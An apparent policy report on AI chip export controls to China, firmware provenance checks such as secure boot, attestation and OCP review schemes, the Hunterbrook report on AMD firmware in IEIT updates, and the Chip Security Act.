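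Malaysia had begun its own inquiry before the rule came out. On 13 November its trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, so it can enforce that requirement if it finds that the chips left after that date. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reports that a Chinese national has been charged over 917 smuggled servers, and that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for its restricted chips.

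The Straits Times reports that Singapore's police had found no offence, but that they warned Alice Huang, barred her from re-entering the country and are still investigating. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing the American rule and has agreed to discuss Megaspeed with Washington. This is a mild response to a rule that restricts one of Singapore's main growth industries. Open opposition would be awkward during a police investigation and just after BIS threatened governments it considers too tolerant.

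Better border enforcement would solve only part of the problem. Customs checks cannot show who is renting a chip that stays in Malaysia, and the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act could confirm only where it is. BIS will have to depend on data centres to identify their customers honestly, including customers that use shell companies.

### Nearly 880,000 chips for China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in return for a payment of 25 per cent to the US government. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, and is a generation behind Blackwell. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into practice with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision replaced the presumption of denial for applications to sell chips of this class to China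 with case-by-case review.

Members of Congress objected to the rule from the start. A week after BIS published it, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for such chips (Roll Call, 2026). When Nvidia disclosed the first approval in February, the senior Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren said in a joint statement that the administration was undercutting national security.

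On 19 November, the day the rule on foreign data centres took effect, the committee published confidential licensing records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the totals as 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved. Hunterbrook Media's *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (2026) has the full figures from the Commerce Department's table, which shows the position on 11 May:

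| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, in more than 50 applications | 3,444,160 |
| Approved, in 21 applications | 879,868 |
| of which AMD's MI325X | 300,000 |
| Shipped | 0 |

Hunterbrook's affiliated fund was betting on a fall in AMD's share price when the newsletter came out, but its totals match the committee's. (Its separate report on AMD firmware has a section of its own later.)

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes have links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, described these chips as "sent to China", but the figure refers to approvals.

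Far fewer chips have arrived. Kessler said in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200. The Commerce Department defends the approvals by citing extra national security conditions in the January rule, and Nvidia says its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

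The smallest of those four approvals was for BYD's 4,000 H200s, which would have a combined TPP of about 63 million, more than five times the amount at which the November rule requires a Malaysian data centre to have a licence to serve Chinese customers. The two policies do not formally conflict, because both require a licence and now allow case-by-case review. The data-centre rule also covers Blackwell chips, which are too powerful for the January policy. But the approvals make it harder to argue that a Chinese company's access to 760 older chips in Malaysia is a serious threat.

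### What allies are being asked to give up

The H200 approvals weaken the American case for tighter Dutch and Japanese controls. Washington wants ASML to forgo sales and perhaps servicing because advanced chips could strengthen China's military. Yet it has licensed American companies to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies that the Pentagon links to that military, and has arranged to take a quarter of the money. During the Cold War, European governments suspected that Washington drew up control lists to protect its own exporters, and the H200 policy gives them new reason to suspect this.

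An American official could reply that an H200 becomes outdated within a few years, while a lithography machine can help produce millions of chips over a much longer life. Selling China some older chips while denying it the means to make its own might also keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. This strategy is coherent, but American companies get the sales while Dutch and Japanese companies bear much of the loss, so an ally could reasonably ask for compensation.

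The United States has also held back on some of its own restrictions. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since the previous October. To avoid raising tensions with Beijing, it had delayed listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and CXMT. Under the MATCH Act, a Dutch company could face American penalties for supplying CXMT, which the US government had chosen not to blacklist. Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip" with China. An ally that had given up sales to support those controls would have no say in any deal between the two countries.

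The November rule is evidence of a harder policy, but not necessarily a lasting one. It appeared in the week Trump was due to visit China, while the administration was divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Congress may make the policy more consistent through the defence bill's block on Blackwell sales to China. Until then, a Dutch minister who refuses to follow Washington can point out that American policy on chips for China changed twice in a year.

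## How the origin of server firmware is checked

Server makers sign their firmware with a secret key, and a well-designed server checks the signature whenever it starts. The operator can also ask for a signed report of what the machine is running. These checks are good at catching files altered after signing, but they reveal very little about who wrote the code or in which country.

### From source code to a signed file

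An imaginary Texan vendor is about to release version 2.4 of its firmware for a server's remote-management controller, the BMC. Its engineers write the source code and keep it in a shared repository. A build system translates the code into instructions for the BMC's processor, adds ready-made components from other suppliers and packs everything into one file, the firmware image.

The vendor then calculates the image's hash, a number that depends on every bit of the file. The hash function SHA-384 produces a 384-bit hash whatever the image's size. Changing a single bit of the image changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

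The vendor signs the image by combining the hash with its private key. Careful vendors keep this key in a hardened device that produces signatures but never releases the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made for that file with that private key.

### Secure boot and measured boot

The server needs a copy of the public key that an attacker cannot replace. Manufacturers permanently store the key, or its hash, in a chip, along with the first code the chip runs. Engineers call this fixed part the root of trust because every later check relies on it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, requires server components to hold such a key securely and use it to check firmware signatures. The root of trust also protects updates and restores corrupted firmware, according to the group's *OCP Security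 Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust*.

In secure boot, the root of trust calculates the hash of the next piece of firmware, checks its signature and does not run it if the check fails. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Nothing checks the first code to run, and it cannot be rewritten, so a mistake in it usually lasts as long as the chip.

Measured boot keeps a record and blocks nothing. Before each stage starts, the stage before it calculates the newcomer's hash, *m*, and adds it to a protected register, *R*:

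R₁ = H(R₀ followed by m₁)

R₂ = H(R₁ followed by m₂)

H is the hash function, and R₀ is a fixed starting value, usually all zeros. Only a restart clears the register, and its final value depends on every stage and their order. Malicious code that starts late can add an entry but cannot remove earlier ones, because that would mean running the hash function backwards.

### Asking a server what it is running

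In attestation, a device reports these measurements to its operator. The operator sends the device a random number. The device signs the number and its measurements with its own key, and the manufacturer's certificate shows which device the key belongs to. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an accurate report recorded earlier. Proposals to check the location of exported AI chips depend on similar signed replies.

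The operator then compares each measurement with a reference measurement, the hash that the vendor says genuine firmware should produce. Suppose it checks two servers that should both be running version 2.4. The hashes below are invented, and shortened to eight characters:

| Firmware | Reference | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC boot loader | 5be07d14 | 5be07d14 | 5be07d14 |
| BMC main firmware | 9f3a61c2 | 9f3a61c2 | 41d8e07b |

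Server A matches on both lines. Server B has the right boot loader but the wrong main firmware. The operator searches the vendor's older references and finds that 41d8e07b belongs to version 2.3, which has a known security flaw. Secure boot let Server B start because the vendor signed version 2.3 and that signature is still valid. Someone may have put the old version back to use the flaw, or a technician may have missed an update.

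If 41d8e07b had matched nothing, the operator would have known only that the firmware was different. Possible explanations include an attack, a special build for one customer, or a debugging mode that an engineer forgot to switch off.

Real hashes have to be much longer than these. An eight-character hash has about 4.3 billion (16⁸) possible values, and a graphics processor could try enough altered files to find a match within minutes. A SHA-384 hash has 96 characters, which makes such a search infeasible.

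Secure boot stops bad firmware from starting, but with attestation an operator can detect it only once it is running. The Open Compute Project therefore argues that cloud companies cannot rely on attestation or purchasing agreements alone.

### NIST's demonstration

NIST tried out much of this process with commercial equipment. Boyens and colleagues wanted to show how an ordinary organisation could confirm that a computer's parts and firmware were genuine, and that nobody had tampered with them in the factory, in transit or in use. The team began with laptops from Dell, HP and Lenovo. It then added a Dell PowerEdge server, an HPE ProLiant server, a server based on an Intel board, and three Seagate hard drives that could attest to their own firmware. The equipment list includes no AI accelerators.

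The method relies on a platform certificate, a signed list of parts that the manufacturer ties to one particular machine. When Dell assembles a server, its tools record the parts and have the server's BMC create a private key that stays inside it. Dell then signs the list. On delivery, the customer runs a program that works without a network connection:

1. It checks Dell's signature on the list.
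2. It challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the private key, which shows that nobody has copied the list from another server.
3. It scans the parts now in the server.
4. It compares them with the list and reports any swapped or missing part.

HPE's program did much the same with a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Intel's version also recorded batch numbers, lot numbers and sourcing information, which makes it closer to a provenance record, though it describes the parts and not who wrote the code.

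For machines already in use, the team concentrated on laptops. Software scanned them repeatedly, compared the results with their certificates and sent any failure to a security dashboard. A product from the security company Eclypsium also took a first scan of each machine's firmware and reported later changes. For servers, the team ran this product on local equipment because data centres often restrict servers' network access. A first scan is a weak starting point, however, because if the firmware is already malicious, later scans will match it.

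Boyens and colleagues left out changes to the operating system and any protection that a customer could not verify electronically. The second exclusion removes most questions about the origin of code, because no scan of a server can show where a programmer worked. The delivery checks also used the manufacturer's own list as the standard, so a customer could detect differences from Dell's list but could not tell whether it was complete.

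The NSA wrote the program that checked the Dell and HP laptops on delivery, and intended it for testing only.

The guide also gives a hypothetical example of a company that has bought counterfeit servers containing malware. Asking suppliers for more provenance information raises the company's costs by 20 per cent and reduces the impact of an attack by 20 per cent. Changing supplier raises costs by 40 per cent and reduces the impact by 80 per cent. The company does both. The figures are illustrative, but it is reasonable to assume that changing to a better supplier helps more than collecting better records.

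### Outside reviewers read the code

NIST's method starts from the firmware that the manufacturer supplied, whereas the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. scheme, launched in 2023, has outside specialists examine the code itself. When Microsoft and Google introduced the scheme, Microsoft explained that many data-centre operators were already paying for such audits, but usually only the operator that ordered an audit benefited from it. Device makers also went through similar audits repeatedly.

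The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the procedure for reviewing firmware. A device maker chooses a reviewer approved by the project, and the two agree on how far the review will go. At the first level, the reviewer reads the source code, including the code fixed in the chip, and looks for ways around secure boot, passwords or keys left in the code, forgotten debugging features and outdated components. The second level adds the boundaries between parts of the device. The third adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that the chip skips a check.

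The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes and writes two reports. The detailed report normally stays confidential. The short one, which the reviewer signs, lists vulnerabilities with a severity score and identifies the firmware by its hash. A maker must publish the short report to claim the scheme's endorsement. An operator can then use the hash to check whether its servers run the version the reviewer examined.

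Device makers choose the firms that review their firmware, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the project puts new reviewers on probation for one year, then renews their approval for one to three years at a time. It can also suspend a reviewer for a serious lapse, such as losing a signing key or endorsing firmware with built-in passwords, and it bars device makers from controlling the firms that review them. These rules should discourage careless work, but reviewers still depend on device makers for business.

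S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, so a maker can complete the review with known flaws in its product. In January 2026 the project added a set of minimum requirements, called S.O.L.I.D. The firmware rules apply to every type of device, including accelerators and network cards, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes one company's review service. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, lists these among them:

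- **Signatures:** the maker signs all production firmware, except the first unchangeable stage, with a method designed to resist quantum computers. The device checks the signature before it installs or runs the code.
- **Rollback:** the device refuses to replace its firmware with an older version and run it.
- **Measurement:** a root of trust measures the code, the security settings and whether debugging is on, and repeats this whenever the firmware reloads.
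- **Disclosure:** the maker supplies a list of software components with every production release and publishes the short report of an independent source code review.

The rollback rule would have kept version 2.3 off Server B. Devices commonly enforce such a rule with a counter that can only go up, and reject any image whose number is lower than the counter. But if version 2.4 crashes, the operator cannot go back to 2.3 and has to wait for the vendor to issue a repaired version with a higher number.

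Hummel also recommends dual signing and a signing transparency log, but requires neither. Under dual signing, the device accepts an image only if both the vendor and the customer have signed it. The log records everything the vendor has signed. A vendor that finds an unfamiliar entry learns that somebody else has used its key, and a customer can check that it did not receive a special version.

Makers declare their own compliance with S.O.L.I.D., and reviewers check the declaration during a S.A.F.E. review, according to *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, one of the approved reviewers. The requirements are an industry standard, not a law, so large customers enforce them by refusing to buy devices that do not meet them. Only one rule deals directly with the origin of code. A maker must disclose whether its cryptographic components are its own work, open source or another company's product,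 but it does not have to name the country they come from.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on a firmware image proves only that someone able to use the vendor's private key signed that exact file. It doesn't show who wrote the code or where. For example, a vendor in Texas could build and sign version 2.4 with fan controls that an engineer in Shenzhen wrote and a contractor in Taipei added to the repository. The signature would be just as valid if Texans had written every line. The certificate that comes with the signature may list a country, but this describes only the company that holds the key.

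A valid signature also does not make the code harmless. The severe flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware was in the company's own product, so an attacker did not need to forge anything. An intruder who reaches the build system, or a dishonest employee, can also insert malicious code before the vendor signs the firmware. Every later check will then succeed, including the comparison with the reference measurement, because the vendor calculates that measurement from the altered file.

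A government that wants to exclude code from a particular country therefore needs other evidence, such as development records, employment contracts and repository access logs. An auditor can look for gaps in these, but no cryptographic check can show that they are complete or true.

### Bills of materials, reproducible builds and source review

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a firmware image, with their versions and suppliers. It is most useful when researchers find a flaw in a common component, because an operator can search its SBOMs for affected servers without asking every vendor. An SBOM can also reveal a component from a banned supplier. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) serves the same purpose for chips and other parts.

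The vendor compiles the software bill of materials (SBOM) and may not know about code that a subcontractor copied from elsewhere. Open-source components are hard to assign to any country, because volunteers and companies in many places may have contributed. An SBOM only names the components and doesn't show how they work, but a vendor may still not want to publish one, because attackers could see which outdated versions it uses and competitors could see its suppliers.

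A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same image. An inspector can read the source of version 2.4, build it independently and calculate the hash. If the hash is 9f3a61c2, the same as that of the firmware on Server A, the inspector has read the source of that firmware. Without this step, a vendor could show an inspector clean code and ship something else, which is why Britain tried to match Huawei's source code to its products.

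When an inspector rebuilds firmware from source, the result often differs from the vendor's image for harmless reasons. A build tool may insert the date and time, record a folder name or process files in a different order. Engineers have to remove such differences, and the inspector has to leave the signature out of the comparison because only the vendor can recreate it. Many images also contain finished components from chip designers. The inspector can only copy these into the new image, so they will match even though the inspector has never seen their source. The images would also match if a compromised build tool added the same malicious code to both.

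An outsider can repeat a build only if the vendor discloses all its own source code, its build settings and the exact tools it used. Most of this is already public for the open-source OpenBMC project. A company that sells closed firmware would have to show its main asset to an inspector, who might work for a foreign government.

A reproducible build cannot show whether the code is safe, so someone still has to read it, which requires the vendor to reveal its source code. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists reducing "competitive objections" to sharing source code among the program's aims. Under S.A.F.E., only one reviewer sees the code, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Buyers see only a short report, so they have to trust the reviewer's judgement as well as the vendor's.

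A clean review does not prove that the code is safe. The S.A.F.E. framework acknowledges that documenting the absence of a vulnerability takes much more work than demonstrating one. A skilled programmer can disguise a deliberate weakness as an ordinary mistake. The scheme also calls for a review of every production version, which could delay an urgent security fix.

A reviewer with access to the repository can read its history, which records the account used for each change. This is probably the best technical evidence of who wrote the code. But like a signature, an account shows only that the change came from someone with the password or key, and a programmer in one country can use an account registered in another.

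### How the checks fail

The most direct attack is to steal the private key, which lets the thief sign malicious firmware that every device of that model will accept. The vendor can cancel the key and issue a new one, but has to get the change to devices that may be offline or rarely updated. Some chips have room for only a few replacement keys. Dual signing limits the damage, because the thief would also need the customer's key.

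Attackers can also exploit a badly written signature check. A device might check one copy of an image and then run another that the attacker has changed since the check. It might misread a deliberately malformed file, or skip the check in a recovery mode that the designers expected to stay secret. A vendor can fix such mistakes in replaceable firmware, but not in the permanent code of the root of trust.

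Missing reference measurements mostly affect small components, such as power supplies, fan controllers and optical transceivers. Some of these components cannot report a measurement at all. Others can report a hash, but the operator cannot tell whether it is correct if the maker publishes no reference. The operator can compare the hashes of identical transceivers and investigate any that differ, but this would not reveal a fault or backdoor that all of them share. This is a large gap because an AI cluster can contain thousands of transceivers.

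All these checks assume that the root of trust is trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whether rival states could use secure boot and similar features to check how each other's AI chips are used. It finds that some versions of these features are already common, but warns of severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. One open research problem it lists is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design. Until engineers can do that on a large scale, a buyer that distrusts a chip's manufacturer has little reason to trust the chip's reports about its own firmware.

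### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Most firmware signatures use older methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Post-quantum signatures rely on different mathematics. Vendors had expected to have years to switch, but a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 gave them a more immediate reason (Anthropic, 2026). The companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

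The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so a server maker cannot tell from their statement whether its own signatures are at risk. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

If firmware signatures are vulnerable to quantum computers, an attacker might eventually forge one without stealing a key, and secure boot would accept the attacker's firmware as the vendor's. Attestation could fail at the same time, because it also depends on signatures. A compromised server could then send its operator a forged report with all the expected hashes. S.O.L.I.D. therefore requires post-quantum methods for both attestation and firmware.

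A web browser can get a new signature method in a software update, but the signature check in a hardware root of trust may be part of its permanent code, which is hard to replace. For this reason, on 2 December NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. It warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to expensive hardware replacement. A data centre that buys servers in 2027 may still be using them in 2032, so their signature checks have to withstand the attacks that exist by then.

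From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). An executive order issued earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. These dates do not bind allied governments or ordinary commercial data centres, but manufacturers may find it easier to sell everyone the same design.

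Vendors also have to choose among the new signature methods. In a separate study, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the main post-quantum signature standards, but not enough to break it in practice. LMS and XMSS avoid that mathematics because they rely only on hash functions. Products that support all three are already on sale. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) advertises one from wolfSSL for firmware signing.

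Every LMS or XMSS signature uses up a one-time key. If a vendor accidentally uses the same key twice, an attacker could forge a signature, so a company that signs firmware at several sites has to keep a strict count of the keys it has used. The NSA also wants new systems to have enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. A root of trust with a second signature method would let a vendor switch if the first one failed, but the designers would have to include that method before the chip is made.

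## The report of AMD firmware in a blacklisted company's servers

On 19 November 2026 Hunterbrook Media reported that new AMD firmware was still appearing in updates from IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the United States had put on the Entity List in March 2025. The report raised the question of when a firmware update becomes an export that needs a licence, but it did not prove that anyone had broken the law.

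### What Hunterbrook found

IEIT is part of China's Inspur group, and the United States listed it over its role in the Chinese supercomputer programme. *AMD Shares Plunge 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hunterbrook found at least six newer versions of AMD's start-up firmware in updates that IEIT released after the listing. The latest update, dated 19 October 2026, contained code that AMD had released in July. AMD finished that version 16 months after the listing, so IEIT cannot already have had it when it was listed.

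AMD calls this code AGESA. It prepares an AMD processor to run when the server starts. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Stock Dives 15% Over Shortseller Report Alleging Export Control Violations*, AMD does not offer AGESA to the public. Server makers receive it under contract and build it into their own firmware, so a company that no longer deals with AMD should not have the newest version.

Hunterbrook also found nearly identical firmware for servers from three companies that were not on the Entity List: Aivres in California, Kaytus in Singapore and Maginfra in China. The files were 99.94 per cent identical, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026).

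Hashes can show that two files differ but not by how much, so investigators have to compare the contents. In the simplest method, a program lines up two files and counts the bytes that agree. Suppose each file is 32 megabytes, a common size for server start-up firmware:

33,554,432 bytes × 0.06 per cent ≈ 20,100 bytes

On that assumption the files would differ in about 20,100 bytes, or as many characters as there are in seven pages of text.

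Some of the match between the files is weak evidence of a link, because firmware contains long stretches of blank padding and any two companies that build servers around the same AMD processor will share AMD's code. Comparison with a file from an unrelated maker, such as Dell, would show how much of the match comes from these common parts. But server makers usually compress much of their firmware, and a small change before compression can alter a long run of bytes in the compressed file. Two teams working separately would therefore be very unlikely to produce files this similar, and the companies probably used the same build or the same engineers.

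The match does not show who wrote the shared code or which company passed it to the others. AMD's signature on its own components could confirm that they were genuine, but not who had handled them. The remaining 0.06 per cent may contain only brand names and settings, but 20,000 bytes is more than enough for a backdoor, so a cautious buyer would also want to know what was in it.

### What remains unproven

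Hunterbrook acknowledged that it could not establish how IEIT obtained the code, whether anyone held a licence for it, or whether an export violation had occurred. It suggested that an affiliated seller might have passed on the firmware but did not confirm this, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026). Hunterbrook also did not find company records linking Maginfra to IEIT. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

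AMD had asked Hunterbrook for more time to answer its questions, then denied the allegations on the day of publication. Faisal reports that in comments to Bloomberg and CNBC, AMD accused Hunterbrook of misrepresenting how AMD does business and said it obeyed US export laws. AMD did not explain in those comments how IEIT got the firmware.

Hunterbrook's affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, was betting against AMD's shares, which closed 7.7 per cent lower that day. Hunterbrook's journalists publish investigations and the fund trades on them, according to 凤凰网's *糟了！AMD的苏姿丰也“出事”了* (2026). The fund could therefore profit from alarming investors even if AMD had done nothing wrong. But IEIT posted the updates itself, so other researchers can check the central finding.

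### When firmware needs a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, define software broadly enough to include firmware. They cover anything in the United States, American items wherever they are, and foreign-made items that fall under the de minimis or foreign direct product rules. Sending software abroad over the internet is an export, just as shipping a server is.

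US export law may apply to the firmware even if engineers wrote it abroad. In 2025 the Californian company Alpha and Omega Semiconductor agreed to pay $4.25 million for sending foreign-designed, foreign-made items from the United States to Huawei, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Settles With Semiconductor Developer Over Exports of Foreign-Produced Electronics* (2025). By the same reasoning, firmware written in India would be subject to US law if AMD sent it to China from a computer in Texas.

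US law covers some code that never enters the country. The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a $36 million penalty for supplying Huawei and its affiliates with about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *News and Updates*. The law also covers downloads. BIS fined Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, $95 million in July 2025 for exports to listed organisations. Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* notes that Cadence had also let three listed parties, one in Russia and two in China, download its software.

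Hunterbrook argues that firmware updates can be exports in the same way and cites a settlement in which each update after a company's listing counted as a separate violation. The argument is reasonable, but no regulator has applied it to AMD.

Much ordinary software is subject to the EAR but can go to most Chinese companies without a licence. The Entity List changes this for the companies on it. BIS's November 2026 entries for the cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR" and set a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). This wording is common, although each company's entry sets the exact terms. Where it applies, even a routine firmware update needs a licence.

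A licence covers only the transactions described in it and in the application, including the items, the parties and the intended use. AMD's approvals to sell MI325X accelerators in China would not cover start-up code for IEIT unless the applications had included it.

The EAR generally do not cover code once its owner has made it public without restricting redistribution, although some encryption software must meet extra conditions. IEIT can therefore download the open-source projects TianoCore and OpenBMC and build firmware from them without an American licence. The Entity List can restrict only the unpublished parts of the firmware, such as AGESA.

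This creates a conflict between export controls and provenance rules. Publishing AGESA's source code would let a foreign inspector read it and try to reproduce the build, but would also largely exempt the code from US export law. A finished firmware file that anyone can download is harder to classify, especially if its terms of use forbid redistribution.

The table lists some possible routes to IEIT, assuming that IEIT's entry covers all items subject to the EAR and that no other control applies.

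| Possible route | Need for an Entity List licence |
|---|---|
| AMD sends the code directly to IEIT | Yes |
| AMD gives it to Aivres in California, which sends it to IEIT | Not for the first step, which is not an export; yes for the second |
| AMD sends it to Kaytus in Singapore, which sends it to IEIT | Not for the first step unless Kaytus is acting for IEIT; yes for the second |
| AMD sends it to Maginfra, which passes it to IEIT inside China | Not for the first step unless Maginfra is acting for IEIT; yes for the second |
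| IEIT extracts it from another company's public update | Depends on whether that update counts as published |

The EAR also cover transfers within a foreign country. In January 2026 the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million after its Shanghai subsidiary had a role in moving more than 800 items to a listed SMIC company within China, according to Torres Trade Law (2026). AMD could also be liable on any of the indirect routes if it knew that the code would reach IEIT.

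### The security cost of withholding updates

AMD delivers security fixes through its firmware packages. In August 2025, for example, it announced fixes for its embedded processors (AMD, 2025). One of the flaws had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code. AMD's fixes, like AMI's, reach customers only through the server maker's updates.

If AMD withholds a package from IEIT, the flaw stays in IEIT's servers after AMD has announced it publicly. Attackers can also compare another maker's firmware from before and after the fix to see what changed. Servers whose owners have no update to install are then most at risk.

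Some of those owners are outside China. Aivres and Kaytus sell servers with almost the same firmware, and if they depend on IEIT's engineers for updates, their customers may have to wait too. It is unclear how many such servers are in allied countries, but even one in a shared data centre could give an intruder a way to attack other machines on the network, including those of organisations that have never bought from IEIT.

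Supplying the updates helps IEIT stay in business. Customers are less likely to buy servers that the maker cannot repair, so withholding fixes is an effective way to pressure the company. AMD's new packages can also add support for newer processors or make existing ones more reliable. American officials might prefer a Chinese military supercomputer to keep its flaws, much as the MATCH Act's supporters want chipmaking machines in China to go unserviced.

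The EAR have an exception that nearly solves this problem. A company may send the original recipient a software update without a licence if the update only corrects errors, does not add capabilities, and applies to software that the recipient obtained lawfully. But Entity List restrictions normally override the exception, so it is usually unavailable for updates to listed companies, where the problem is most serious.

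The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has allowed limited maintenance before. After it listed Huawei in May 2019, it issued a temporary general licence that let companies support Huawei's existing networks and phones, including with software updates. The licence expired in August 2020. In September 2025, BIS adopted a policy of case-by-case review for applications to supply the Belarusian airline Belavia, to determine whether the items were for maintaining and using its commercial passenger fleet.

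A similar policy for server firmware could allow security fixes and forbid new features. To separate the two, AMD would have to build and test extra versions of its code. The policy would also be harder to enforce than one for aircraft parts, because an airline can fit a spare part to only one aircraft at a time, whereas IEIT could install the same file on a hospital's server and a military supercomputer. BIS would have to decide whether protecting the hospital justified the risk of the supercomputer getting the same fixes.

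### Who owns Aivres?

Aivres used to be called Inspur Systems, and IEIT's 2022 annual report listed it as a subsidiary. A later legal dispute over who owned it was settled without a court ruling on the question. AMD lists Aivres among the makers of servers that use its Instinct accelerators, and Aivres announced one such server in June 2025, three months after the United States listed IEIT. An Aivres manager told Hunterbrook that the company shipped to China and neighbouring countries but would not name specific destinations. Such sales can be legal, depending on the goods and the buyer.

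The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the companies it names. The United States listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list IEIT until two years later. The 50 per cent ownership rule that covered Nexperia was meant to close this gap, but it is suspended until 10 January 2027, Faisal reports.

If the rule returns, it will probably cover Kaytus, whose audited accounts list IEIT as its ultimate holding company. Hunterbrook found no comparable record for Maginfra. Aivres is the hardest case because, even if IEIT owned all of it, a delivery from AMD to Aivres within California would not be an export. The Entity List would apply only when somebody sent the code abroad.

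Until then, BIS can add affiliates one by one, as it did with Megaspeed and its six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. This gives exporters a definite list of names to check, but a listed company can set up a new affiliate faster than officials can investigate it.

However, exporters cannot rely on the list of names alone. In the Cadence case, employees of the company's Chinese subsidiary hid that sales to one customer were meant for a listed military university. Cadence was still liable, partly because the links between the customer and the university gave it "reason to know". Aivres's former name and IEIT's annual report are public, so AMD would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to ask questions. It is not publicly known whether AMD asked, or what Aivres answered.

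Ownership matters just as much to an American data centre that wants to buy an Aivres server. The machine would count as American under a provenance rule based on where the seller is registered. A rule based on ownership would depend on a question that the settlement left open, and neither rule would establish who wrote the firmware. The servers that IEIT sells under its own name start up with code from AMD, and an engineer in Jinan, where IEIT is registered, could have written code for a server sold by a Californian company. The buyer would need Aivres's development records to find out who wrote the firmware, but could start by comparing it with IEIT's, as Hunterbrook did.

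## The Chip Security Act: enforcing export rules through the chip

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to provide a way of checking that AI chips sold abroad have not gone on to China or another restricted country. Most current controls take effect when a company applies for a licence or ships the goods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that these controls rely on officials to detect diversion through third countries but give them no means of doing so.

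As of 9 December 2026 the act was awaiting final votes in Congress, in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act.

### From compulsory tracking to a choice of checks

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed site inspections and company certifications.

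The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the legislative record on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page lists a 42–0 vote.

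The details below come from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defence bill on 28 June. Negotiators may have changed some of them by December.

The bill covers AI chips for data centres that American law already controls, and computers containing them. It excludes ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. A BMC sold separately would also be outside it. For covered products, Commerce could accept several kinds of check:

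- **Inspection:** periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- **Company attestation:** a regular statement that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. (This is a company's word, not a server's signed report.)
- **Signals from the chip:** an exchange of messages with a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.
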